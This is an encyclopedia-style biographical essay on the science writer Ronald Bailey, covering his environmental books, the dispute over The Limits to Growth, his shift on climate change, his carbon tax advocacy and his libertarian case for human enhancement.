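# Ronald Bailey: science correspondent at Reason and author

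## Education, early journalism and Ecoscam (1993)

Ronald Bailey (born November 23, 1953) is an American science writer and a libertarian, meaning he believes government should limit individual liberty, private property and markets as little as possible. He has worked since 1997 for *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, where he is the science correspondent. He writes books about the environment, economics and biotechnology, and has spent much of his career checking old forecasts of disaster against what happened.

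Bailey grew up in Washington County, Virginia, and graduated from the University of Virginia in 1976 with a degree in philosophy and economics. He worked briefly as an economist at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before going into journalism. According to PBS's 1998 biography *About Ronald Bailey*, he was associate producer of *American Interests*, a foreign affairs series on public television, from 1985 to 1987, and a staff writer at *Forbes* from 1987 to 1990. He then spent a year as a reporter for *The Tico Times* in San José, Costa Rica. He produced *TechnoPolitics*, a weekly series on science policy, in 1992 and 1993, and was the founding producer of another weekly series, *Think Tank*, for two and a half years.

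In 1993 Bailey published his first book, *Ecoscam*, and became the first Warren T. Brookes Fellow in Environmental Journalism at the Competitive Enterprise Institute. In 1997 he joined *Reason*, which still listed him as its science correspondent in June 2026. He has won prizes, including one for an article on brain enhancement, and in February 2004 he sent written testimony to a House subcommittee for a hearing on how science affects public policy.

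### Reason, the Institute and the oil money

A Boston University student named Lanny Friedlander started *Reason* in 1968 as a mimeographed sheet. Three later owners set up the nonprofit Reason Foundation in 1978 to carry the magazine's ideas into policy research, and the foundation now publishes the magazine. The Competitive Enterprise Institute is a nonprofit in Washington that campaigns for free markets and against regulation.

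The Institute's fellowship gave Bailey several months to research a book on technology policy, which he never finished. It also led to a series of books he edited, including *The True State of the Planet* (1995) and *Earth Report 2000* (1999). Bailey meant them as an answer to *State of the World*, the gloomy annual report of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group. Each had chapters by specialists on population, food, forests, fisheries, air pollution and global warming. In the 1995 book, the climatologist Robert Balling relied on satellite readings that indicated the atmosphere had cooled slightly since 1979. In *Earth Report 2000*, Roy Spencer of NASA reported a warming of 0.06°C per decade, about a quarter of what climate models projected. Corrections to the satellite record later raised these figures, and Bailey changed his mind about warming in 2005. The 1995 book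 was one of several optimistic books about the environment published around that time, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Environmental Fevers, Cold Facts* (1996) discussed it alongside works by Julian Simon, Aaron Wildavsky and Gregg Easterbrook.

Bailey's critics have often pointed to his affiliations. DeSmog, a website that tracks opponents of climate policy, has a profile titled *Ronald Bailey* that lists his positions at the Institute and at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and notes that he has no peer-reviewed research on climate. The profile also attributes to Bailey a passage from *The True State of the Planet* about "bureaucratic inertia" keeping the greenhouse issue alive. This looks like a mistake, because the passage refers to the evidence "reviewed in this chapter," and Balling wrote the chapter on warming.

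In September 2006, Bob Ward of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to the oil company ExxonMobil to complain that it funded groups, 39 by his count, that misled the public about climate change. Bailey assumed that the Reason Foundation was on the list and replied in a Reason column, *Confessions of an Alleged ExxonMobil Whore*.

Bailey disclosed that ExxonMobil had given the Reason Foundation a little over $250,000 since 2000, and that he owned 50 shares in the company, which he had bought in 2002. He also said that in the early 1990s he had refused $5,000 from someone at Exxon to write an article on global warming for its in-house magazine. For the books he edited, the Competitive Enterprise Institute had paid him a fixed sum, he had chosen the authors, and the Institute had no right to edit what they wrote. He said nobody at any of these organizations had ever asked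 him to change his reporting. He argued that donors choose think tanks and policy magazines that already share their opinions, rather than changing those opinions by giving money. His best evidence was a $20,000 gift that ExxonMobil made to the foundation in January 2006, five months after he had publicly given up his doubts about warming.

That gift makes it hard to believe that the company was buying Bailey's climate columns. It does less to answer the broader worry that corporate donors keep open the institutions where skeptics find work, and "money follows opinion" is more or less an admission that they do. Bailey also admitted that Exxonsecrets, a website run by the environmental group Greenpeace, had found payments to Balling, one of the scientists he chiefly relied on. But the most damaging part of the Reason column is Bailey's statement that, as a skeptic of government action, he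 had hoped the science would show warming to be a minor problem, so that nobody would need to go through the politics of dealing with it. That hope seems a more likely source of error than a check from an oil company. The environmental magazine Grist's *Bailey's mea culpa* took roughly this view, saying that Bailey had been wrong to put his own judgment above that of the UN's climate panel, but that his admission was admirable and rare.

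### The argument of Ecoscam

In the preface to *Ecoscam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse*, which DeSmog quotes, Bailey explained why he wrote the book. At school he had read *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. As a first-year student in 1972 he read *The Population Bomb*, by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, and *The Limits to Growth*, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a computer model to study how population and industry might exceed the planet's resources. The books left him and many of his generation "profoundly disheartened." By 1993 he thought they had also slowed economic growth and added to human misery, and he promised to hold their authors "strictly accountable" for what they got wrong.

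In Ecoscam, Bailey argues that respected people repeatedly and wrongly predict the end of the world, and that they make much the same mistake each time. In his view, they treat humanity as a herd grazing a fixed pasture, but people who begin to run short of something look for more of it, use less, invent a substitute or have fewer children, and markets reward them for doing so. Most of the ten chapters cover one scare each: overpopulation and famine, the exhaustion of minerals, the new ice age that some climatologists expected in the 1970s, nuclear winter (the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would block the sun after a nuclear war), biotechnology, the ozone layer and global warming. The first and last chapters discuss why predictions of doom catch on, which Bailey blames on government funding, interest groups and a sensational press.

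Bailey's strongest criticism is of Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now." There were famines in the 1970s, but none on that scale. Bailey (2004) testified to Congress that food per person had risen 26 percent since 1970 while the world's population nearly doubled.

Reviewers of *Ecoscam* were predictably divided. In *Bad News Bearers*, a 1993 review for Reason published four years before Bailey joined the magazine, David Lips of the free-market foundation Liberty Fund called the book persuasive and meticulously researched, but he found the prose glib in places and the treatment of nuclear war too cavalier. Publishers Weekly's 1993 review called it an unsettling, thought-provoking polemic. The Kirkus Reviews critic hated it, complained that Bailey had left out the pollution of Eastern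 Europe, the state of Mexico City and the misery of sub-Saharan Africa, and dismissed it as "a suitable tract for libertarians."

That last reviewer made a serious objection, writing that without scientists speaking out, there would probably be no laws to curb pollution and no unleaded gasoline. If a warning leads people to act and the disaster then doesn't happen, that doesn't show the warning was foolish. Bailey can't dismiss this objection in general, and anyone who scores old forecasts has to check in each case whether people acted on the problem. The objection doesn't defend Ehrlich, though, because he had said that no crash program would help.

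Ehrlich and the biologist Anne Ehrlich replied in 1996 with *Betrayal of Science and Reason*. They coined the word "brownlash" for efforts to play down environmental problems, and named Bailey and Easterbrook among its practitioners. They charged that such writers treated every disagreement between climatologists as doubt about the warming itself, when scientists were actually disputing its probable speed and the changes in rainfall. This description of the climate science has aged well. The Ehrlichs were not disinterested, and a generally friendly reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology (*In Defense of Environmentalism*) remarked that they too had been known to exaggerate.

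### Did The Limits to Growth predict that oil would run out by 1992?

The most lasting charge in *Ecoscam* concerns predictions in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and readers can check it against a single printed table. Bailey first made the charge in "Dr. Doom," a *Forbes* article of October 16, 1989, about Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded the modeling method behind *The Limits to Growth*. Bailey called the 1972 book "as wrong-headed as it is possible to be." According to Bailey, it had predicted that the world would use up eight minerals and fuels by 1993 "at 1972 rates of growth." Gold would go first, in 1981, oil would run out in 1992, and copper, lead and natural gas would go last, a year later. He repeated the list in *Ecoscam*, by which time most of the dates had passed.

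The numbers come from a table of nonrenewable resources in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. (The Club of Rome, an international circle of businesspeople and scholars, had commissioned the study.) For each mineral or fuel the authors took the reserves known at the time and worked out three figures. The first is the number of years those reserves would last if the world went on using the same amount every year. They called this the static index, *s*, and it is simply reserves divided by annual use. The second assumes that use grows each year at a steady rate, *r*. Growing use eats up a fixed stock faster, and the formula for the years remaining is

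ln(*rs* + 1) / *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take petroleum. Known reserves would have lasted 31 years at constant use, and use was growing at 3.9 percent a year. So *rs* is 0.039 × 31, or about 1.21. The logarithm of 2.21 is about 0.79, and dividing by 0.039 gives 20 years. For the third figure the authors ran the same formula with five times the known reserves, to allow for discoveries. For petroleum that gives 50 years, so five times as much oil lasts only two and a half times as long. This was the lesson about exponential growth that they wanted readers to take away.

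| Resource | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years at growing use, five times the reserves | 1972 plus the "growing use" figure | Bailey's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 | 1981 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 | 1985 | 1985 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 | 1987 | 1987 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 | 1990 | 1990 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 | 1992 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 1993 | 1993 |
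| Lead | 26 | 21 | 64 | 1993 | 1993 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 | 1994 | 1993 |

Bailey added the "growing use" figure to 1972, correctly except for a one-year error on natural gas.

It is harder to say whether *The Limits to Growth* presented those figures as predictions, but its wording was less careful than its defenders suggest. The book described the growing-use index as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth in consumption continued, and said copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the then-current rate of growth. A reader in 1972 could understandably have taken this to mean that copper would run out in 1993.

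But on the page after it introduced the index, *The Limits to Growth* said that real availability over the next few decades would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either index could express. It then turned to a fuller model that included ore grades, costs, new technology and substitution. Chromium, its example, would last 420 years at constant use and 95 years if use kept growing. The fuller model gave about 125 years, because rising prices push people to use less and switch to other metals. The book's own forecast was vaguer and looked much further ahead. It said that if demand kept growing exponentially, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years.

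The figures assumed that consumption would keep growing at the same rate and that no new deposits would be found. Bailey's *Forbes* sentence kept the first assumption ("at 1972 rates of growth") but dropped the second, which turned an illustration into a prediction. Nobody at MIT believed the second assumption, so the authors included another column that allowed for new discoveries. Others who repeated the charge tended to drop the first assumption too. In his *Reason* review, Lips wrote flatly that the study had predicted the end of gold by 1981, tin by 1987 and petroleum by 1992.

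The fullest rebuttal comes from Ugo Bardi, who teaches physical chemistry at the University of Florence. In *Cassandra's curse*, Bardi (2011) calls Bailey's accusations "just plain wrong" and says Bailey had taken one set of numbers from a long book and ignored the rest. The numbers came from a table meant only to show what continued exponential growth would do, and in none of the book's scenarios did the economy collapse before the first decades of the 21st century. According to Bardi, three economists had made the same charge in *The New York Times* in 1972 without much effect, and Bailey's article was the turning point after which *The Limits to Growth* became a laughingstock.

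Bardi is right on his main point, that Bailey presented a conditional calculation as a forecast, but he probably overstates Bailey's influence. His leading example is the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who wrote in the early 1990s that by the book's estimates gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should already have run out, with natural gas to follow within eight years. Bardi says Stavins took this straight from *Forbes*. But silver isn't on Bailey's list, and Bailey had gas running out in 1993, so Stavins may well have misread the table on his own.

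Donella Meadows, the 1972 book's lead author, and her co-authors had been protesting for years. Nine months before "Dr. Doom" appeared, one of them said in the Los Angeles Times' *Futures Terrible and Terrific* that they had written it "not to predict doom" but to challenge the myth that growth answers every problem. Meadows (2012) returned to the subject in a column written when Easterbrook's 1995 book was new, complaining that critics cite the 1972 book's supposed failure to suggest that other alarming forecasts will fail too.

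Bailey does not seem to have answered Bardi by name, but his wording has shifted over the years. In 2004 he told Congress that *The Limits to Growth* had projected the exhaustion of "known world supplies" at the growth rates its authors expected. This restored the missing condition about growth rates, but he also gave a single date, 1992, for zinc, gold, tin, copper, oil and gas, and that date fits only oil. In the same testimony, he recalled going to MIT while he worked at *Forbes* and asking Forrester what had happened to the forecasts. Forrester answered, "I think we stressed the physical resources side a little too much."

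Bailey's 2012 Reason column, *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, is more careful. He says that the researchers "calculated" how fast growing consumption could use up known reserves, acknowledges that they expected new discoveries, and tests their more generous estimates. He calculates that, with five times the 1972 reserves and growing use, the world in 2012 should have had one year of mercury left, two of silver, eight of copper and ten of petroleum. Those dates have all passed, and miners and drillers still extract all four.

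This is a much better argument than the one in *Forbes*, and it comes with an explanation. Reserves are only the part of a mineral in the ground that companies have located and can extract at a profit, and companies don't spend money looking for ore they won't need for half a century. In 1970 the world had about 280 million metric tons of copper reserves. Over the next four decades miners dug up about 400 million tons, and in 2011 reserves stood at 690 million. At constant use, known copper would have lasted another 36 years as of 1972, 33 years by the figures Bailey gave Congress in 2004, and 43 years as of 2012. Since that figure stayed roughly the same for forty years, it doesn't predict when copper will run out. None of this settles the authors' hundred-year forecast about cost, and Bailey ended the column by acknowledging that only time would tell.

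### The exception: CFCs

Bailey sided with the regulators on one of the scares in *Ecoscam*, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do to the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals as coolants in refrigerators and propellants in spray cans. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In the 1980s researchers found that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning, and governments agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

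Bailey thought that campaigners had badly overstated the danger. He called the ozone thinning "less a crisis than a nuisance," a phrase Publishers Weekly quoted. But he accepted that CFCs contributed to the Antarctic hole and that a further build-up over the next century might damage crops and cause more nonfatal skin cancer. He therefore concluded that "it makes sense to phase out the use of CFCs." He also praised the 1990 London agreement, which tightened the treaty, as an example of science and democratic politics working normally.

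This took some independence in 1993. The Ehrlichs devote several pages to popular writers of those years, such as Dixy Lee Ray and the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who held that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the stratosphere than industry did. Volcanic chlorine mostly dissolves in steam and rains out, while CFCs don't dissolve. Yet none of the three reviewers mentioned Bailey's conclusion. Lips listed ozone depletion among the threats that Bailey "dismisses," and the Kirkus Reviews writer summarized his view as "trivial."

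The exception also bears on the objection about warnings that work, because scientists raised an alarm, governments acted, and the damage began to reverse. In 2016 researchers reported in the journal *Science* that the Antarctic ozone layer had started to heal. Bailey welcomed the news in a Reason post, *Ozone Hole Over Antarctica Is Closing, Reports Science*, and explained how a libertarian could have backed an international ban. In his view every environmental problem arises in an open-access commons, a resource that nobody owns and anybody can use, so nobody has a reason to look after it. Governments can either turn the commons into property, which he prefers, or regulate it. With air pollution, he wrote, there are "significant barriers to assigning property rights," so the remaining option was to regulate it by treaty.

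He didn't spell out the barriers, but they are easy to see. The owner of a fishery or a forest can keep others out. But winds carry CFCs from a refrigerator in Ohio around the world, so no owner could fence off a share of the ozone layer or work out whose refrigerator had damaged it. The 1993 passage that Bailey quotes in the post doesn't mention property and argues only from the costs of letting CFCs accumulate.

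## Global warming, The End of Doom (2015) and Ten Global Trends (2020)

Bailey changed his mind about global warming in August 2005. Until then he had argued that the warming was slight and harmless, relying mainly on a temperature record from satellites. When researchers found errors in that record, he gave up the argument the day they published. But for more than a decade afterwards he still expected the warming to be mild.

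### The satellite record

In 2002 Bailey edited *Global Warming and Other Eco-Myths*, another collection for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. John Christy, a climatologist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, wrote the chapter on warming. He and Roy Spencer had built the satellite temperature record, which then showed the lower atmosphere warming by only 0.06°C per decade since 1979. Christy expected a very slow rise "with which we can easily cope." The book didn't deny that the earth was warming, and Bailey explained in his 2006 Reason column that "myth" referred to the idea that warming would be catastrophic.

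Climate models and thermometers on the ground both showed much faster warming than satellites did. Bailey favored the satellite data because, he said, he tends to trust data over computer models. But the satellite data also depended on a good deal of modeling. Satellites measure microwaves given off by oxygen, and researchers have to convert those readings into air temperatures and correct for changes in each satellite's orbit.

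The disagreement between the records was a real puzzle. In his defense, Bailey quoted a 2001 US National Academy of Sciences report that described the gap as "difficult to reconcile" with what scientists understood about the atmosphere. He didn't quote the report's opening statement that greenhouse gases from human activity were causing temperatures to rise.

On August 11, 2005, the journal *Science* published three papers on the disagreement between temperature records. Bailey reported on them the same day in Reason's *We're All Global Warmers Now*. Carl Mears and Frank Wentz of the company Remote Sensing Systems had found that the satellites' drift introduced a false cooling. Correcting for it raised Christy and Spencer's trend from 0.088°C to 0.123°C per decade. Mears and Wentz made further adjustments and got 0.193°C. A team led by Steven Sherwood of Yale found a false cooling in the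 weather balloon data as well, because researchers had overcorrected for sunlight heating the instruments. Surface thermometers gave 0.15°C, between the two corrected satellite figures. Bailey wrote that anyone who still thought there was no global warming "ought to hang it up."

He also concluded that the lower projections were now more likely. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Climate change modellers vindicated*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same papers, quoting climate scientists who said the discrepancy had been mostly resolved in favor of the models. The expected warming depended a lot on which satellite team was right. Christy and Spencer's corrected trend, extended in a straight line, gives another 1.2°C by 2100, while their rivals' trend gives about 2.0°C.

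### Why a libertarian backed a carbon tax

In February 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a summary of its fourth report. The panel found a more than 90 percent chance that human greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. Bailey wrote in a Reason column that if the debate over whether people were contributing to global warming "wasn't over before, it is now," and that "climate change Pollyannaism" no longer looked tenable.

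As he had with CFCs, Bailey reasoned that nobody can own a share of the atmosphere, so governments can only choose how to regulate it. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Under a carbon tax, it charges for each ton and lets companies decide how much to emit. Bailey had expected to prefer cap-and-trade because it creates a market, but he favored the tax in Reason's *Carbon Taxes Versus Carbon Markets* (2007).

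His main evidence was the European Union's carbon market, then two years old. The price of a permit had climbed from about 10 euros a ton to 30. Then, in May 2006, an audit found that several governments had issued permits for 66 million tons more than companies were emitting. The price quickly fell below 9 euros, and by February 2007 it was under 1 euro. Bailey thought governments would always be tempted to cheat like this, because generous permits keep energy cheap for their own industries. A tax also avoids the need to estimate future emissions. To set a cap for China, negotiators have to guess how much it would otherwise emit decades from now, but every country can start from a tax of zero. Bailey took much of this from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who proposed a tax of about $17 a ton at first, rising to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100.

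The main objection is that a tax doesn't guarantee any particular cut in emissions. Bailey answered that governments can adjust the rate until emissions fall by the desired amount, which assumes that politicians will keep raising an unpopular tax. He also gave up on the European market too early. The EU later tightened the cap and auctioned many of the permits. By 2024 a permit cost around 65 euros, and emissions from the power plants and factories in the scheme had fallen to about half their 2005 level, though subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to the drop.

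Bailey defended a carbon tax before *Reason*'s donors in October 2007, in a debate that the magazine printed as Reason's *Carbon*. Lynne Kiesling, an economist at Northwestern University, leaned toward cap-and-trade. Fred Smith, the president of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, rejected both policies. He argued that restricting energy could do more harm than warming, and that richer, freer societies with better crops and cheaper electricity would adapt. This argument is reasonable if the warming is small, so Bailey asked him how large a rise over the next century would worry him. Smith answered, "Over 20 degrees, certainly," which is more warming than any realistic finding about the climate could show.

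America's Future's *I Want to Believe?* (2008), a profile by the journalist Sean Higgins, describes how people reacted to Bailey's switch. Smith told Higgins that he hadn't seen Bailey write anything on warming that fit a libertarian vision. Environmentalists mostly still saw Bailey as an enemy, but the blogger Megan McArdle said that his change of mind had cemented her own. Bailey admitted to Higgins that he had probably discounted the evidence because he had seen environmentalists "be so wrong so many times before." The profile's most useful criticism comes from Chris Mooney, who wrote *The Republican War on Science*. He called the admission admirable but saw no reason to assume, as Bailey still did, that the warming would be minor.

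### What he conceded in 2020

For the next decade Bailey was what climate bloggers call a lukewarmer, someone who accepts that people are warming the planet but expects little warming. The surface record seemed to support him. It showed warming of about 0.05°C per decade between 1998 and the early 2010s, less than half the rate since 1951, and he reported this "hiatus" as evidence that climate models predicted too much warming. In January 2016 the blogger behind thinc.blog's *The Weekend Wonk* (2016) called Bailey's attack on his latest video the sanest it had received, which he compared to being the freshest corpse in a zombie series. He then printed Bailey's reply without interruption.

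Bailey spent the summer of 2019 rereading the science for "Climate Change: How Lucky Do You Feel?", which *Reason* printed in January 2020. He published the details online in *What Climate Science Tells Us About Temperature Trends*. It is much more careful than his columns of the 1990s, partly because he checks the skeptics' best arguments one by one.

Bailey also examined Christy's claim that the models fail in the tropics. On average, the models showed the air high above the tropics warming by 0.328°C per decade, while four satellite records averaged nearly 0.17°C. Bailey agreed that this was a real error and looked for its source. In the models, the air there warms about one and a half times as fast as the sea surface, because warm water evaporates and releases its heat higher up. The tropical sea surface had warmed by about 0.11°C per decade, which implies about 0.165°C for the air, almost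 exactly what the satellites measured. So the models were about right on how the air responds to the sea surface but overestimated how fast the sea surface would warm, mainly because they missed a stretch of the eastern Pacific that had stayed cool.

He conceded a good deal more:

- The hiatus had ended, and later corrections indicated that the warming had continued more or less throughout it.
- Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2007, 14 had made forecasts consistent with the observed warming, once researchers allowed for actual emissions.
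- US government scientists had not exaggerated the warming by adjusting old temperature data. Taken together, their adjustments to the land and ocean records reduced it.

Bailey also made his own forecast. Carbon dioxide stood at 415 parts per million and was rising by nearly 3 a year, so it would reach 560, twice the preindustrial level, in about 50 years. If warming continued at 0.17°C per decade, temperatures would rise another 0.85°C by then, on top of the 1°C that had already occurred, and would keep rising afterward. He was "not feeling nearly as lucky" as before, and his earlier belief that temperatures would not rise much above 1.5°C now seemed too optimistic to him.

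He still believed that growth and technology would help future generations handle most of the problems. He rejected the idea of a cliff edge at 2030 or at 1.5°C and called the highest emissions scenario, which many studies had treated as business as usual, exceedingly implausible. In 2022, according to DeSmog, he promoted a study by Roger Pielke Jr. as evidence that 4°C of warming by 2100 was not a real possibility.

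Bailey was probably right about emissions. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, although that is a middle estimate and warming could be greater if the climate is more sensitive. His warming rate already looks too low. Climate scientists now put human-caused warming at about 0.27°C per decade, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above preindustrial levels. Earlier, *Ecoscam* had contrasted a satellite trend of 0.06°C per decade with the IPCC's projection of 0.3°C. NASA's surface record for 1979 to 2018, as Bailey reports it, shows 0.18°C per decade, halfway between the two.

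### The argument of The End of Doom

Bailey published *The End of Doom: Environmental Renewal in the Twenty-first Century* in 2015, before that last change of mind. It covers much of the same ground as *Ecoscam* with better data and a milder tone. The seven main chapters argue that:

1. World population will probably peak this century, because women have fewer children when they are educated and their children survive.
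2. The world isn't running out of oil, metals or food.
3. The precautionary principle does more harm than good.
4. Synthetic chemicals haven't caused a cancer epidemic, and death rates from cancer are falling.
5. Genetically modified crops are safe to eat and good for the environment.
6. Climate change is real but manageable.
7. Forecasts of mass extinction have been greatly exaggerated.

The argument about resources comes from the economist Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. People can then profit by finding more of it, using less of it or inventing a replacement, as telephone companies did when they swapped copper wire for glass fiber. The new supply or substitute brings the price back down, often below where it started. This requires secure property rights, so that people profit from looking after a resource, and open markets,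 so that newcomers can sell a better idea. Simon didn't regard population growth as a threat, because more people means more inventors.

In 1980 Simon challenged Paul Ehrlich to bet on the future price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell they would pay him. World population grew by about 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

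The bet is good evidence that population growth doesn't have to make metals more expensive, especially since Ehrlich picked the metals. But metal prices swing widely, and economists who later replayed the bet over the 20th century found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of the ten-year periods. The longer record of falling prices relative to wages is better support for Simon. Simon's argument also depends on resources having prices, and nobody pays a price for emitting carbon dioxide or wiping out a beetle that no one owns. Bailey recognizes this and usually proposes creating property rights where possible, but that remedy is weakest for climate and extinction, the subjects of his last two chapters.

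The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that supports action on climate change, reviewed the climate chapter and said Bailey had earned his view that warming could become a significant problem through years of covering the science and the politics. By then Bailey's emphasis had moved from taxing carbon to making clean energy cheap. He argued that cap-and-trade and international agreements had failed, and that innovation and an end to fossil fuel subsidies would make low-carbon energy far cheaper than fossil fuels this century. The prices of solar panels and batteries have since fallen faster than most forecasters expected, which supports his argument, though German and Chinese subsidies did much to build those industries. DeSmog criticized Bailey's statement that the models were "running hotter than actual temperatures" and pointed out that a Cato Institute grant had funded the book.

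### The precautionary principle

Bailey titled his third chapter "Never Do Anything for the First Time," which is what he thinks the precautionary principle amounts to. Under this principle, governments should restrain a new activity until there is good evidence that it is safe. He had in mind strong versions like the 1998 Wingspread Statement, in which a group of environmentalists and scientists put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new.

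Bailey has two main objections to the precautionary principle. Nobody can prove that a thing is safe before anyone has tried it, so a strict reading of the principle would forbid almost everything. The principle is also lopsided, because regulators who follow it consider the harm a new technology might do but ignore the harm the technology might prevent. Delaying a pest-resistant crop may spare people some unknown risk, but farmers keep spraying insecticide in the meantime. Bailey would rather let people try things, watch for problems and fix them.

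The best reply is that trial and error only works if people can recover from the error. In 2014 the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and several colleagues proposed limiting the principle to irreversible harms that could spread worldwide, and leaving ordinary risks to cost-benefit analysis. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration is weaker still. It says only that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Bailey's objections are strong against the Wingspread version but barely apply to Rio's, and his own reasoning has been similar to Rio's. He supported phasing out CFCs while the science was still uncertain, and in his 2020 climate article he wrote that the speed of warming made "the wait-and-see approach increasingly risky."

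### Ten Global Trends

In 2020 the Cato Institute published *Ten Global Trends Every Smart Person Should Know: And Many Others You Will Find Interesting*, by Bailey and Marian Tupy, who edits Cato's website HumanProgress. It is a book of charts with a page or so of text for each, drawn from public sources such as the World Bank and the UN. The ten main trends are:

1. enormous growth in the world economy
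2. falling extreme poverty
3. more abundant resources
4. a coming peak in population
5. the near disappearance of famine
6. more land returning to nature
7. the move to cities
8. the spread of democracy
9. fewer wars between countries
10. fewer deaths from natural disasters

For resources, Tupy and the economist Gale Pooley had developed a measure they call the time price, which is how long a person has to work to buy something:

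time price = money price / hourly income

They applied it to 50 commodities, including food, fuels and metals. Between 1980 and 2017 the average price fell by about 36 percent after inflation, while average hourly income around the world rose by about 80 percent. A basket that took 60 minutes of work to buy in 1980 therefore took about 21 minutes in 2017 (0.64 divided by 1.80 is roughly 0.35). This is a sensible way to compare prices across decades, because it includes both cheaper goods and higher pay. The result is an average, though, so a worker whose pay hadn't grown would have gained only from the 36 percent fall in prices. The method also leaves out any damage, such as pollution, that the price doesn't include.

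Not all of the trends have continued since 2020, and extreme poverty has fallen only slowly. The World Bank, which now defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day, estimates that the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to a little over 800 million in 2025, roughly one person in ten. Most of the decline came from fast growth in Asia. Most of the people still in extreme poverty live in sub-Saharan Africa, where incomes have grown much more slowly, and the Bank expects little further progress by 2030.

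The spread of democracy has reversed. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates every country's political system, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. About 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies.

War has become deadlier too. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 76,000 deaths from organized violence in 2019, the year before the book came out, and nearly 160,000 in 2024. It also counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, more than in any other year since its records began in 1946. Those conflicts killed about 1.6 of every 100,000 people in the world that year. The rate was around 22 in 1950, when the Korean War began, but about 0.3 in the early 2000s.

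## Liberation Biology (2005) and the case for human enhancement

Bailey's *Liberation Biology* (2005) defends nearly everything biotechnology might do for people, with chapters in favor of longer lives, the defeat of disease, stem cells, cloning, genetic choice by parents, modified crops and drugs that change the mind. At a debate that August, printed as Reason's *Who's Afraid of Human Enhancement?* (2006), he asked the audience to imagine a family reunion in 2100 where the oldest guest, aged 150, plays touch football with her 30-year-old great-great-grandson, and nobody in the family has ever caught a cold. Bailey called his desires modest, saying he only wanted to make people stronger and smarter, restore nature "and make death optional."

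Bailey calls himself a libertarian transhumanist. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities beyond present human limits. Some transhumanists want governments to pay for enhancements and make sure everyone gets them. Bailey wants governments neither to forbid nor to require enhancements, even if most voters disagree. *The Case for Enhancing People* (2011) is his shortest full statement of the case. In this essay, he argues that people should be free to decide about their own bodies and reproduction, that the benefits are large, and that it is better to correct harms through experience than to ban technologies in advance.

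### Who gets to decide

In a 2005 interview about *Liberation Biology*, Bailey told Luke Ford that people should be free to do what they like so long as they don't harm anyone else. In 2011 he added an argument from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that because thoughtful people will always disagree about the deepest questions, it is unreasonable for one group to use the state to impose its answers on the rest. Bailey says that support for enhancement is a reasonable answer to such questions, so even a democratic majority may not outlaw enhancement. This stretches Rawls's argument, because he was protecting whole outlooks on life, and a government can respect somebody's outlook while still regulating the drugs they buy.

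The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doesn't think human enhancement is a private choice. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, and that changing that nature would endanger those rights. He wanted a federal agency to draw "red lines" between healing the sick, which it would encourage, and improving the healthy, which it would restrict. It's hard to know where such a line would go. In Bailey's February 2003 Reason article "The Battle for Your Brain," the biologist Joe Tsien remarks that a century earlier people might have considered the onset of Alzheimer's disease a normal part of aging.

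Bailey answers the worry about equality by pointing out that slavery and aristocracy were common when everyone was unenhanced, and that people's political ideals, not their biology, have changed over the past two centuries. This counters the view that natural equality guarantees equal treatment, but it doesn't fully answer Fukuyama's worry. Opponents of slavery won partly by showing that the supposed natural differences between masters and slaves were false. If some people really were far more intelligent from birth, reformers would need a different argument. Bailey doubts that such a gap will arise, because he expects pills to be cheap enough for nearly everyone and genetic engineering to give children good genes that others already get by luck.

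Critics also questioned whether people could really refuse enhancement. In Reason's *Letters* (2003), a reader complained that Bailey had glossed over this. Bailey's article had argued that people already face pressure to earn degrees and buy better software, and that plenty of them resist. In 2011 he pointed to the Amish, who decide for themselves which technologies to adopt. The New Atlantis' *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, a long reply to his essay, found little reassurance in this example because the Amish live on the margins of American society. It predicted that leaving a child unenhanced would become as taboo as smoking.

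Bailey's 2003 article gives this worry some support. In it, he suggested that society might one day "hold people responsible if they fail to take drugs" that would stop them from harming others. By 2011 he was warning that voters would be tempted to impose useful enhancements on everyone, which he opposed.

### Would longer lives be better?

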